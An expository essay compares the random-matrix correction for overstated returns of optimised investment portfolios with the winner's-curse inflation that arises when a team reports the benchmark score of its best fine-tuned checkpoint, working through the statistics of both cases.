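# Does the random-matrix correction for optimised portfolios apply to benchmark gains from choosing the best checkpoint?

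## Two ways of reporting a best result from noisy data

Anyone who picks the best of several options by a noisy measurement and then reports that same measurement will, on average, report too high a number. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It happens even when every measurement is unbiased, because the choice favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Finance and machine learning both face this problem, and finance has a correction for its version, taken from random-matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers.

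### An investor and a training team

An investor wants to divide money among p assets, say 300 shares. In the standard method, which Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952, the investor picks the portfolio weights (the fraction of the money in each asset) that give the highest expected return at a chosen level of risk. This requires the true mean return of every asset and the true covariance matrix, a table of how much each return varies and how closely each pair moves together. Both are unknown, so the investor computes sample means and covariances from n months of past returns and optimises as if they were the true values. The resulting best return is the plug-in optimum, and it equals the average return that the chosen weights would have earned in those same n months.

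For 300 assets, the covariance matrix alone has 45,150 separate entries to estimate, which leaves much room for error. Bai, Liu and Wong (2016), in *Making Markowitz’s Portfolio Optimization Theory Practically Useful*, prove that when p and n are both large, the plug-in return exceeds the best return actually available by a factor that depends only on the ratio p/n. They call this "over-prediction". Other researchers measure the same problem with the Sharpe ratio, which is mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. Kan, Wang and Zheng (2024), in *In-sample and out-of-sample Sharpe ratios of multi-factor asset pricing models*, say that investors cannot realistically attain the Sharpe ratios that multi-factor models show on the data used to fit them.

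In the second case, from machine learning, a team fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on examples of some task. Every so often during training, the team saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Afterwards it runs all K checkpoints on the same n questions, or items, marks each answer right or wrong, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest percentage of right answers. The items used to make this choice are called the selection set. If the team then publishes the chosen checkpoint's percentage on the selection set, it has done much the same thing as the investor.

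*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested how much of the gain from picking the best checkpoint carries over to items not used to pick it. The study used 75 completed training runs, each with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. It split the evaluation items into halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both. The picked checkpoint led by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain in these runs was therefore limited to the items used for picking. Most of the runs were small mathematical fine-tuning jobs, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

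A public leaderboard sorts its entries by score, so anyone who quotes the top score has selected a maximum, even without meaning to. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Each entry's score was an unbiased estimate before the sorting, but they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high.

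The choice can be among checkpoints, prompts or alternative outputs of one model. Each option is a candidate, and K is the number of candidates.

### Why the largest of several fair estimates is too high

Suppose two checkpoints would each answer 60% of all possible items correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, each scores either 58% or 62% on a test, with equal probability and independently of the other. The four possible pairs of scores are then equally likely.

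| First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Score the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 58 | 62 | 62 |
| 62 | 58 | 62 |
| 62 | 62 | 62 |
| **Average: 60** | **Average: 60** | **Average: 61** |

Each column of scores averages 60, so neither test is biased. The reported score averages 61 because the higher of the two scores is 58 only when both checkpoints are unlucky.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, work through a similar two-option case and then make the errors positively correlated. If the two checkpoints are always lucky or unlucky together, only the first and last rows of the table can occur, and the reported score averages 60 again. Picking the highest score doesn't select for good luck when luck affects every candidate equally.

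The general statement needs little more. Write μ_k for the true value of candidate k and X_k for its estimate, and suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that E[X_k] = μ_k, where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Then

E[max X_k] ≥ max μ_k.

To see why, let b be the candidate that is truly best. Its estimate X_b is one of the X_k, so the maximum is at least X_b in every repetition. Averaging both sides gives E[max X_k] ≥ E[X_b] = μ_b, where μ_b is the largest true value. The proof does not require a bell curve or independence among the candidates. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, reach the same result for K models on one shared validation set by applying Jensen's inequality to the maximum, which is a convex function. They also show that, for a given pattern of errors, the excess over the best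 true value is greatest when all candidates are equally good. If one candidate is so far ahead that no error could move it out of first place, the excess is zero.

Real differences among the candidates reduce the average disappointment more slowly than Smith and Winkler's well-known original figures suggest. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, their original article gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard errors. Their 2007 correction raised this to 0.54, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. The wrong figure still circulates; for example, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the uncorrected page.

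The inequality also applies to the investor, even though there are now infinitely many portfolios to choose from. For any weights fixed in advance, the average return over n months is an unbiased estimate of the expected return. Optimisation takes the largest of these estimates over all permitted weights. Unlike the team, the investor must also estimate risk. A mix of assets whose ups and downs happened to cancel in the sample looks safer than it is, so the risk limit allows a larger position in it.

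### The reported value, the best attainable value and the value of the choice

Suppose three checkpoints have true accuracies of 61, 60 and 59, and score 60, 63 and 58 on the selection set. The team keeps the second checkpoint. Three numbers now describe the outcome:

- The reported value is 63, the winner's score on the selection set.
- The best attainable value is 61, the true accuracy of the first checkpoint, which the team passed over.
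- The value of the choice is 60, the true accuracy of the checkpoint the team kept.

The reported value is 2 points above the best attainable value, which is 1 point above the value of the choice. The value of the choice cannot exceed the best attainable value. The reported value can fall below both if the selection set is unusually hard, but by the inequality its average is at least the best attainable value.

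For the investor, the reported value is the plug-in return, the best attainable value is the return of the portfolio built from the true means and covariances, and the value of the choice is the expected return of the plug-in weights in new months. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) calls the excess of the reported Sharpe ratio over the best attainable one "noise fit", and the shortfall of the chosen portfolio below the best attainable one "estimation error". The investor almost always has some estimation error, because estimated weights almost never equal the ideal ones. A team choosing from a short list of checkpoints, however, can pick the best one and have no estimation error, and it is certain to do so if all the checkpoints are equally good.

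A correction can therefore estimate either the best attainable value or the true value of the candidate chosen, and both fields contain examples of each. Bai and colleagues correct the plug-in return towards the best attainable return. The Sharpe ratio criterion removes both gaps, so it estimates how the fitted portfolio will perform. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, build confidence intervals mainly for the true mean of the selected candidate, and treat the value of the truly best candidate as a separate problem. A team about to release a model needs to know the true performance of the model it chose. Even an accurate estimate of the best attainable value would overstate that performance whenever the team had not picked the best candidate.

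Inflation is the selected candidate's reported score minus its true score on the whole population of items, which is 3 points in the example. Teams often report an improvement over an earlier model instead of a bare score. The overstatement of a gain is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on fresh items. Hu and Tang (2026) draw this distinction in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and point out that the overstatement equals the new model's inflation minus the earlier model's. If the earlier model was also selected for its score on the same items, part of the inflation cancels. If it was fixed beforehand, its score is unbiased, so the overstatement equals the new model's inflation on average.

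### Twenty checkpoints, 500 items

Most of the calculations use one example. A team has 20 checkpoints from one training run and a selection set of 500 items. Every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60%, and so does the baseline, a model the team fixed before it looked at any score. No choice among the 20 can bring a real gain, so any gain the team reports on average is overstatement.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A model's true accuracy is its average over that population, and its score on the 500 items is an estimate of it. For right-or-wrong answers, a score of s on n items has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). With s = 0.6 and n = 500, this is √(0.24/500) = 0.0219, or 2.19 percentage points, which is about 11 items.

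Much of that error is common to all the checkpoints. If the 500 items happen to be a little easier than the population, all 20 scores go up. Following the model that Hu and Tang use for competing rewrites of a prompt, one can write each score as

score = true accuracy + shared noise + own noise,

where the shared noise takes the same value for every candidate and the own noise is independent from one to the next. The example assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the scoring errors of any two checkpoints. The shared part then makes up 80% of the variance and the own part 20%, so the own noise has a standard deviation of 2.19 × √0.2 = 0.98 points, or about five items. Only this smaller part can decide which checkpoint comes first. It will carry the top score about 1.8 points above 60 on average.

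The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results is usually close to the variance of one model's results. For two equally variable models, this implies a correlation near 0.5. Wang also notes that similar models tend to do similarly on each question, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are about as similar as models get. A correlation above 0.5 is therefore reasonable for them, at least when each checkpoint gives the same answer every time. Randomness in generating the answers adds to each checkpoint's own noise and lowers the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the own noise would be 1.55 points.

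### Michaud's enigma and the optimizer's curse

In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Michaud asked why so many investment practitioners ignored portfolio optimisation despite the strong theory behind it. He concluded that they had good reason, because optimisation tends to maximise the effect of errors in its inputs and, without constraints, can do worse than putting equal amounts into every asset. He called the optimisers "estimation-error maximizers", but recommended adjusting the inputs and imposing sensible constraints rather than abandoning them. Broadie, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, later found by simulation that the errors can be surprisingly large and that they grow with the number of securities. Random-matrix theory then provided a formula for that dependence.

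Smith and Winkler studied the problem in decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of several courses of action and recommends the one with the highest estimate. By "true value" they mean the value the consultant would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. They argued that a client who always follows the recommendation should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the consultant's estimates are unbiased. Harrison and March had written about disappointment after decisions in 1984, and animal breeders had long had an equation for the effect. Smith and Winkler named it the "optimizer's curse" and proposed a Bayesian remedy they called "disciplined skepticism", which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives the prior more weight when the estimate is noisier.

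The two fields arrived at different kinds of correction. The investor's correction depends only on the ratio between the number of assets and the number of observations. The team in the example could compute the same kind of ratio from its 20 checkpoints and 500 items. Would the random-matrix correction, or any part of it, then give the right amount to subtract from the best checkpoint's score, and if not, what would?

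## How random-matrix theory corrects an optimised portfolio

The investor's overstatement depends mainly on the concentration ratio y = p/n, the number of assets divided by the number of observations. With 300 assets and 500 months of returns, y is 0.6. In classical statistics, p stays fixed as n grows, so y falls to zero and the estimation errors disappear. In random-matrix theory, p and n grow together at a constant ratio. Some errors then remain, but they settle at values that the investor can calculate and remove.

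### The problem the investor solves

Bai and colleagues write the problem as follows. Let c be the list of weights, μ the list of true mean returns and Σ the true covariance matrix. The investor chooses c to

maximise cᵀμ, subject to cᵀΣc ≤ σ₀² and cᵀ1 ≤ 1.

Here cᵀμ is the portfolio's expected return, cᵀΣc is its variance, and σ₀ is the largest standard deviation the investor will accept. The second condition limits the sum of the weights to the available capital, and any money left over goes into a riskless asset. A weight may be negative, which means selling borrowed shares.

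If the portfolio hits the risk limit before the capital runs out, the best return is

R = σ₀√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

The term under the root is the square of θ, the highest Sharpe ratio that any mix of the p assets can reach, so R = σ₀θ. If the capital runs out first, the formula is longer but uses the same quantities, chiefly the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹.

Replacing μ and Σ with the sample means x̄ and the sample covariance matrix S gives the plug-in return σ₀θ̂, where θ̂² = x̄ᵀS⁻¹x̄. The chosen weights would have had a Sharpe ratio of θ̂ over the same n months, so correcting either the plug-in return or this Sharpe ratio also corrects the other.

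### Small eigenvalues and their reciprocals

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of p assets are the variances of p particular uncorrelated mixes of those assets. If the assets themselves are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues from n observations spread out on both sides of 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread when p and n are large. For y = p/n, the eigenvalues fill the interval from a = (1 − √y)² to b = (1 + √y)², with density √((b − x)(x − a))/(2πxy) at the point x. With 500 observations, the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.21 for 5 assets and from about 0.05 to 3.15 for 300 assets.

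El Karoui (2010) points out in *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs* that an optimised portfolio puts too much money into a mix with a sample variance of 0.05, because the mix's true variance is 1, the same as every other mix's.

The size of the effect comes from the inverse. The eigenvalues of S⁻¹ are the reciprocals of those of S. Suppose two mixes both have a true variance of 1, and their sample variances are 0.5 and 1.5. The sample variances average 1, which is right. Their reciprocals are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, and that is too high. Any spread around 1 has this effect, because 1/x rises faster below 1 than it falls above it. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the average eigenvalue is 1 and the average reciprocal is

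γ = 1/(1 − y),

which is 2.5 when y = 0.6.

Real assets are correlated and have unequal variances, but this doesn't change the factor. S equals Σ^½S₀Σ^½, where S₀ is the sample covariance matrix of uncorrelated data with variance 1. In the ratio of μᵀS⁻¹μ to μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, the effect of Σ cancels and only the noise in S₀ remains. For normally distributed data, the eigenvectors of S₀ point in random directions, so a fixed list of means is no more likely to line up with the eigenvectors of small eigenvalues than with those of large ones. The ratio therefore tends to the average of the eigenvalues' reciprocals, which is γ. An investor can compute γ from p and n without knowing the true covariances.

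### The factor √γ and the bootstrap

Return is proportional to the square root of x̄ᵀS⁻¹x̄, so Bai and colleagues obtain a factor of √γ for the plug-in return. The factor is 1.12 at y = 0.2, 1.58 at y = 0.6 and 3.16 at y = 0.9. Their proof requires finite fourth moments but not normal returns. In a simulation with 252 assets, the true best return was 14.71. The plug-in return was 21.00 (1.43 times the true value) with twice as many observations as assets, and 48.74 (3.31 times) at y = 0.9. The theorem gives factors of 1.41 and 3.16.

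An investor could simply divide by √γ. The paper instead uses a parametric bootstrap, a method that estimates an error by re-creating it on artificial data:

1. Compute x̄, S and the plug-in return R̂ from the real data.
2. Draw n artificial observations from a normal distribution with mean x̄ and covariance S.
3. Optimise again on the artificial data to get a second return, R̂*.
4. Report R̂ + (R̂ − R̂*)/√γ.

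Step 2 treats the real sample as the truth. If optimising on the real data multiplies R by √γ, then optimising on the artificial data multiplies R̂ by √γ again, so R̂* is about γR. The gap R̂* − R̂ is therefore √γ times the gap R̂ − R that the investor wants to remove, which is why step 4 divides by √γ. Substituting R̂ = √γR and R̂* = γR gives exactly R.

With 500 observations and 300 assets, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated return from 97.30 to 0.82. At 350 assets, the error fell from 220.43 to 1.59, a factor of 139. Correcting the weights the same way helped much less, reducing their mean squared error at 300 assets from 4.14 to 1.63.

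The method first appeared in 2009, and two of its inventors later criticised it. *The Best Estimation for High-Dimensional Markowitz Mean-Variance Optimization* (Bai, Li and Wong, 2013) reports that the bootstrap estimate is too low in simulations, but the evidence for a consistent downward error is mixed. In the 30 simulation runs the paper lists for 300 assets, the corrected return is above the true value about as often as below it. The paper also finds that the bootstrap portfolio's weights and their risk are no better than those of the plug-in portfolio, and sometimes worse. It proves that the factor √γ holds only in some situations, while in others the plug-in return is too high by a different factor. The proposed replacement re-estimates the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix before optimising, using an equation that links the spread of the sample eigenvalues to that of the true ones.

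### Noise in the means

The theorem assumes that the squared Sharpe ratio, θ² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, grows in proportion to n, which matters more than either of these criticisms. Doubling both the number of assets and the number of months must roughly double θ², without any ceiling. The simulations follow this pattern, with the best return rising from 9.77 with 100 assets to 22.29 with 500. The paper's formula for the plug-in weights implies a risk limit of 1, so these returns are Sharpe ratios per period. By comparison, Kan and colleagues report a monthly in-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.133 for the American stock market from 1967 to 2021, and 0.599 for the best of seven multi-factor models.

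With Sharpe ratios as high as 10 or 20, errors in the estimated means hardly matter. With realistic ones they dominate. To see this, suppose for a moment that the investor knows Σ and estimates only the means. The sample mean is x̄ = μ + e, where the error e has covariance Σ/n. Then

x̄ᵀΣ⁻¹x̄ = θ² + 2μᵀΣ⁻¹e + eᵀΣ⁻¹e.

The middle term averages zero. The last term is the sum of the squares of p standard normal errors, divided by n, so it averages p/n = y. Each asset therefore adds 1/n on average to the squared Sharpe ratio because its mean is uncertain. Positive and negative errors both increase this term, since the optimiser can buy an asset that looks good and sell short one that looks bad.

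If the investor must estimate Σ as well, the inverse multiplies the whole sum by 1/(1 − y). For a true Sharpe ratio that stays bounded as p and n grow, the in-sample value therefore tends to

θ̂² → (θ² + y)/(1 − y).

The added y comes from noise in the means, and the division by 1 − y comes from inverting the covariance matrix. El Karoui separates three cases by the size of θ². If θ² grows without limit, only the division matters, as in the theorem with √γ. If θ² stays bounded, both the division and the added y matter. If θ² shrinks to zero, θ̂² still tends to y/(1 − y), so the optimised portfolio appears to have a positive Sharpe ratio even though the true ratio tends to zero.

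El Karoui also used elliptical models to test how much the formula depends on returns being normally distributed. In these models, a random volatility factor makes all assets calm in some months and turbulent in others. The multiplier on θ² is then at least 1/(1 − y) and usually larger, so a correction based on normal returns is usually too small. The extra term y/(1 − y) is the same across these models, and it is the larger of the two terms when signals are weak. Correlation between returns in successive months changes both terms.

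For independent normal returns there is also an exact result for any p and n. Kan and colleagues show that θ̂² has the same distribution as the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables (sums of squared normal draws). The numerator has p degrees of freedom and noncentrality nθ², and the denominator has n − p degrees of freedom. In other words, θ̂²(n − p)/p follows a noncentral F distribution. The numerator averages nθ² + p, and the reciprocal of the denominator averages 1/(n − p − 2), so

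E[θ̂²] = (nθ² + p)/(n − p − 2).

Solving for θ² gives the unbiased estimator that Kan and Smith (2007), in *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, state:

estimate of θ² = ((n − p − 2)θ̂² − p)/n.

It assumes a covariance matrix computed with divisor n. Bai and colleagues define S with the more common divisor n − 1, which makes θ̂² smaller by the factor (n − 1)/n. An investor who uses that version should first multiply θ̂² by n/(n − 1).

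### An example with 100 assets and 500 months

Suppose the best attainable monthly Sharpe ratio is θ = 0.30, or about 1.04 a year, and the investor has 500 months of returns on 100 assets. Then y = 100/500 = 0.2, and the average squared in-sample Sharpe ratio is (45 + 100)/398 = 0.364.

| Quantity | Monthly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Best attainable | 0.30 |
| Reported in sample | 0.60 |
| Reported value divided by √γ | 0.54 |
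| Bootstrap estimate with the 1/√γ scaling | 0.39 |
| Two-part correction | 0.30 |
| Earned by the chosen weights in new months | 0.15 |

Dividing by √γ removes only the covariance part and leaves an estimate nearly twice the truth. The two-part correction estimates θ² as (398 × 0.364 − 100)/500 = 0.09, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.30. The estimate of θ² is right on average, but by Kan and Smith's variance formula its standard deviation here is about 0.044, half the size of the 0.09 it estimates. Occasionally the estimate will be negative, and the investor then has no evidence that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

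The bootstrap does better than plain division because the means of the artificial observations are also noisy. It is still inaccurate because the factor 1/√γ is correct only for the covariance part.

A test on real data by Bai and colleagues shows the same effect. They took 500 days of returns on S&P 500 companies up to the end of 2005, drew random sets of stocks, and computed the plug-in and bootstrap-corrected returns. The table gives their averages over 100 draws. The last column uses the exact formula above, with θ = 0 and a risk limit of 1, to give the typical plug-in return if no stock had any true excess return.

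| Stocks | Plug-in return | Bootstrap-corrected return | Plug-in return expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.205 |
| 50 | 0.319 | 0.174 | 0.334 |
| 100 | 0.459 | 0.230 | 0.501 |
| 200 | 0.717 | 0.315 | 0.819 |

The plug-in returns are no higher than noise alone would produce, apart from a negligible difference at 20 stocks. The data are therefore nowhere near the strong-signal case the theorem assumes, although the stocks may still have had nonzero expected returns, which are hard to detect in 500 days. With 20 stocks, y is 0.04, so the theorem implies a reduction of about 2%. The bootstrap reduced the return by about 40%, which is close to what it would do to pure noise. With 100 stocks, the daily Sharpe ratio after the bootstrap was still 0.230, or more than 3.5 a year. The two-part correction makes the estimated θ² for those 100 stocks slightly negative.

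### When a bootstrap misjudges the error

Bai and colleagues drew artificial data from a normal distribution so that the covariance matrix would have an inverse. The more familiar nonparametric bootstrap draws n months from the real sample with replacement, so on average only about 63% of the original months appear. With 350 assets and 500 months, the resample usually contains fewer distinct months than assets, so its covariance matrix has no inverse.

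Even when the inverse exists, El Karoui shows that the nonparametric bootstrap gives the wrong size for the error, however large p and n are. The repeated months act like the turbulent months of an elliptical model and spread the eigenvalues further. For normal data, the multiplier in the resampled data is no longer 1/(1 − y) but a larger number s, which solves

E[1/(1 + y·s·τ)] = 1 − y,

where τ, the number of times a given month appears, follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. At y = 0.2, s is about 1.58, while the real multiplier is 1.25. The noise in the means also looks too large: when the true means are zero, the bootstrap produces a squared Sharpe ratio of s − 1, or 0.58, where the real data produce 0.25. An investor who relied on it would overestimate the error and correct too far.

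A parametric bootstrap can recover the covariance multiplier correctly, but El Karoui warns that using it naively to estimate the error in the efficient frontier (the curve of lowest attainable risk for each target return) again gives an answer that stays wrong in large samples. The example shows how this can happen with the squared Sharpe ratio. In the large-sample limit, the real error is 0.3625 − 0.09 = 0.27. The bootstrap treats the inflated value 0.3625 as the truth, arrives at (0.3625 + 0.2)/0.8 = 0.70, and so estimates the error as 0.34. Using the two-part formula directly avoids this problem and needs no simulation.

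### What the chosen weights earn

For the value of the choice, Kan and colleagues give the limit of the Sharpe ratio that the plug-in weights earn in new months. Its square is

θ⁴(1 − y)/(θ² + y).

The Sharpe ratio the investor will get can be written as θ multiplied by two factors. The factor θ/√(θ² + y) is the loss from using the wrong means, and √(1 − y) is the loss from using the wrong covariances. In the example these are 0.557 and 0.894, so the investor will get 0.15, compared with the 0.60 reported and the 0.30 that was possible with perfect knowledge.

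The plug-in weights can appear to beat the optimum when only return is measured. In one simulation by Bai and colleagues with 100 assets and y = 0.5, the best return within the risk limit was 9.77, yet the plug-in weights had a true expected return of 13.89 because they broke the limit. The weights satisfy the limit when the investor measures risk with S, but S understates the risk of the mixes that the optimiser selects. The average squared reciprocal of an eigenvalue under the Marchenko–Pastur law is 1/(1 − y)³, so the portfolio's true standard deviation tends to σ₀/(1 − y), which is twice the limit at y = 0.5. Halving every weight would bring the risk back to σ₀ and reduce the return to about 6.9, well below 9.77.

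When p is small, the large-sample formula for the portfolio's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio is less reliable than the one for θ̂². Kan and colleagues compared both with exact results for three and six factors over 120 months. The in-sample formula worked well, but the out-of-sample one missed a long tail of bad outcomes. With six factors and a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, estimation error has a 70% chance of reducing the ratio by more than a fifth. They also prove that the in-sample ratio is positively correlated with the size of the later drop out of sample.

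Estimation error also explains only part of the gap in real data. When Kan and colleagues fitted the seven multi-factor models on the first half of the years 1967 to 2021 and measured them on the second half, the Sharpe ratios fell by 47% to 71%. They then repeated the exercise on data resampled from the whole period, so that conditions were the same in both halves, and the average falls were only 5% to 23%. They suggest several explanations for the rest, including changes in the market after researchers publish a model and the possibility that published models were selected from many attempts, but no formula based on p and n corrects for either of these.

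### Corrections for the earned Sharpe ratio

Paulsen and Söhl, in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, estimate what the chosen weights will earn with a very short formula:

ρ̂ − k/(Tρ̂),

where ρ̂ is the in-sample Sharpe ratio, T is the length of the sample and k is the number of free parameters. A portfolio of k + 1 assets has k parameters, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the Sharpe ratio. With k = 5, T = 10 years and an annual in-sample ratio of 1, the estimate is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. In long samples, about half of the deduction corrects the reported value down to the best attainable one, and the other half covers the shortfall of the chosen weights.

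The criterion is exactly unbiased if the errors in the means are normal, the optimisation is unrestricted and the investor knows the covariance matrix Σ. The last condition matters a lot at y = 0.2. If the investor in the example knew Σ, the in-sample ratio would be about 0.54, and the criterion and the earned ratio would both be 0.17. When Σ is estimated, the in-sample ratio rises to 0.60 and the earned ratio falls to 0.15, but the criterion rises to 0.27. Paulsen and Söhl accept the assumption that Σ is known because covariances are much easier to estimate than means when there are few assets, and because more frequent observations improve the estimates of the covariances but not of the means.

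Simulations in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) partly support them. Errors in the covariance matrix usually mattered less than errors in the predicted returns. With 500 assets, however, estimating the matrix further inflated the in-sample Sharpe ratio, and with fewer observations than assets the out-of-sample ratio was almost zero. In-sample ratios can also be extreme on real data. *Double Descent in Portfolio Optimization* (2024) reports a monthly in-sample ratio of 5.89 for 600 assets, or 20.4 annualised.

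The criterion can also be used to decide how many assets to include. Paulsen and Söhl simulated 100 independent markets, of which only the first 50 had non-zero Sharpe ratios, and used five years of data to choose how many to include in the optimisation. Portfolios chosen by their criterion had an average true Sharpe ratio of 0.893, against 0.364 for the Akaike criterion, a standard rule that penalises each extra parameter. The Akaike criterion did better on a different measure, which also penalises taking too much risk. Neither criterion corrects for picking the best of many separate strategies, for which finance uses the deflated Sharpe ratio.

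Meng, Cao and Wang (2024), in *Estimation of Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratio for High Dimensional Portfolio Optimization*, do not assume that the covariance matrix is known. They add a regularisation matrix to S, which keeps the smallest eigenvalues away from zero, and use random-matrix theory to estimate the portfolio's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio from the in-sample data alone. The estimate converges to the correct value as p and n grow at any constant ratio, including ratios above 1. The true eigenvalues may all be bounded, or some may grow with the size of the problem, as happens when one market-wide factor moves most shares. Any number of eigenvalues may grow when y is below 1, but that number must stay fixed when y is 1 or more, in which case the 2025 revision also places a weak requirement on how fast they grow.

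Meng and colleagues suggest computing the estimate for several amounts of regularisation and keeping the best. The chosen estimate is itself subject to the winner's curse.

In *Maximizing the Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratio*, Lassance (2026) uses the theory to change the portfolio itself. He derives the mean and variance of the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio for portfolios based on sample means and covariances, then looks for the combination with the highest expected ratio. If the investor can hold a riskless asset, maximising expected utility (return minus a penalty for risk) comes close to maximising the expected Sharpe ratio. A 2021 version of the paper had treated the two aims as exactly equivalent in this case. If all the money must go into risky assets, the two aims lead to different portfolios.

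Across several real data sets, an equal mix of the paper's four strategies had an average annual Sharpe ratio of 0.847 after trading costs. A minimum-variance portfolio with an improved covariance estimate, which doesn't require estimating means, had a ratio of 0.732. The advantage is modest and comes from limiting how strongly the weights respond to noisy estimates, which correcting the reported number cannot do.

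## How much choosing the best of many candidates inflates a score

The easiest case to calculate has K candidates with the same true accuracy μ and independent, normally distributed scoring errors, each with standard deviation σ. Candidate k then scores μ + σZ_k, where Z_k is a standard normal draw, and the top score is μ + σ max Z_k. On average it exceeds μ by

inflation = σκ_K,

where κ_K, the expected normal maximum, is the average of the largest of K independent standard normal draws. The number of items matters only through σ, which falls as 1/√n, and the number of candidates matters only through κ_K.

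### The expected normal maximum

The largest of K draws lies below z only if all K of them do. The probability of that is Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that one draw lies below z. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its average is

κ_K = ∫ z K Φ(z)^(K−1) φ(z) dz,

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density. For K = 2 the integral is 1/√π, or 0.564. There is no explicit formula for general K. Teichroew published precise values for up to 20 draws in 1956, and *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) still takes its values from his tables. A computer can now evaluate the integral for any K.

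Many papers use √(2 ln K) instead, which is an upper bound on κ_K. de la Pena and colleagues derive a bound of this type with a short argument. For any positive θ, the exponential of θ max Z_k is at most the sum of the exponentials of θZ_k, and that sum has expected value K e^(θ²/2). Jensen's inequality then gives κ_K ≤ (ln K)/θ + θ/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at θ = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). The bound also holds for correlated errors because the argument doesn't assume independence.

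| K | κ_K | √(2 ln K) | Excess of √(2 ln K) over κ_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 54% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

The two columns approach each other very slowly. Even for a million candidates, √(2 ln K) is about 8% too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the next term of the expansion, which subtracts (ln ln K + 1.38)/√(8 ln K) from √(2 ln K). With that term, the approximation for 20 candidates is 1.94, which is 4% too high.

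κ_K itself also grows slowly. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the inflation by 1.74, and a team could offset this by using three times as many items.

### Errors that all candidates share

When all candidates answer the same items, each error is the sum of the shared noise, C, and the candidate's own noise, W_k. If all have true accuracy μ, the top score is

max (μ + C + W_k) = μ + C + max W_k.

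C does not affect the choice and averages zero, so the inflation is κ_K times the standard deviation of the own noise alone. If any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, this is

inflation = σ√(1 − ρ) κ_K.

For the team with 20 checkpoints and 500 items, each checkpoint's own noise of 0.98 points gives 0.98 × 1.87 = 1.8 points of inflation. The full standard error of 2.19 points would give 2.19 × 1.87 = 4.1 points, which would be right if each checkpoint were tested on its own 500 items, or 10,000 items in all.

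The same cancellation can be seen by comparing two checkpoints item by item. Their scores differ only because of items that exactly one of them gets right, so items that every checkpoint gets right, or every checkpoint gets wrong, don't affect their ranking. In the example, two checkpoints disagree on about 48 of the 500 items. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either checkpoint, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √48, or about 7 items. That is 1.39 points, which is √2 times each checkpoint's own noise of 0.98 points.

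Real candidates are rarely all equally correlated. For normal errors, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* cites a comparison theorem that covers unequal correlations. If every pairwise difference varies at least as much in one set of scores as in another, the first set has at least as large an expected maximum. For example, if the correlations among the 20 checkpoints ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, the inflation would lie between 1.3 and 2.2 points.

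A related benefit appeared in image recognition, where many groups had reused the same test sets for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of the time were highly similar. It showed, both in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets a test set be reused more before its results become misleading.

### Candidates of unequal quality

Now suppose the better of two checkpoints has a true lead of d, and the noise in the difference between their scores has standard deviation s. The better checkpoint's own error averages zero, so a team that always picked it would have no inflation. The weaker one wins only when the noise favours it by more than d, and the reported score then includes that extra luck. Averaging over all outcomes gives

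inflation = s φ(d/s).

The inflation is largest when the true gap d is 0 and falls off like a bell curve as the gap grows. For two of the example's checkpoints, with s = 1.39 points, the inflation is 0.55 points if their true scores are equal, 0.43 points if they differ by 1 point and 0.05 points if they differ by 3 points.

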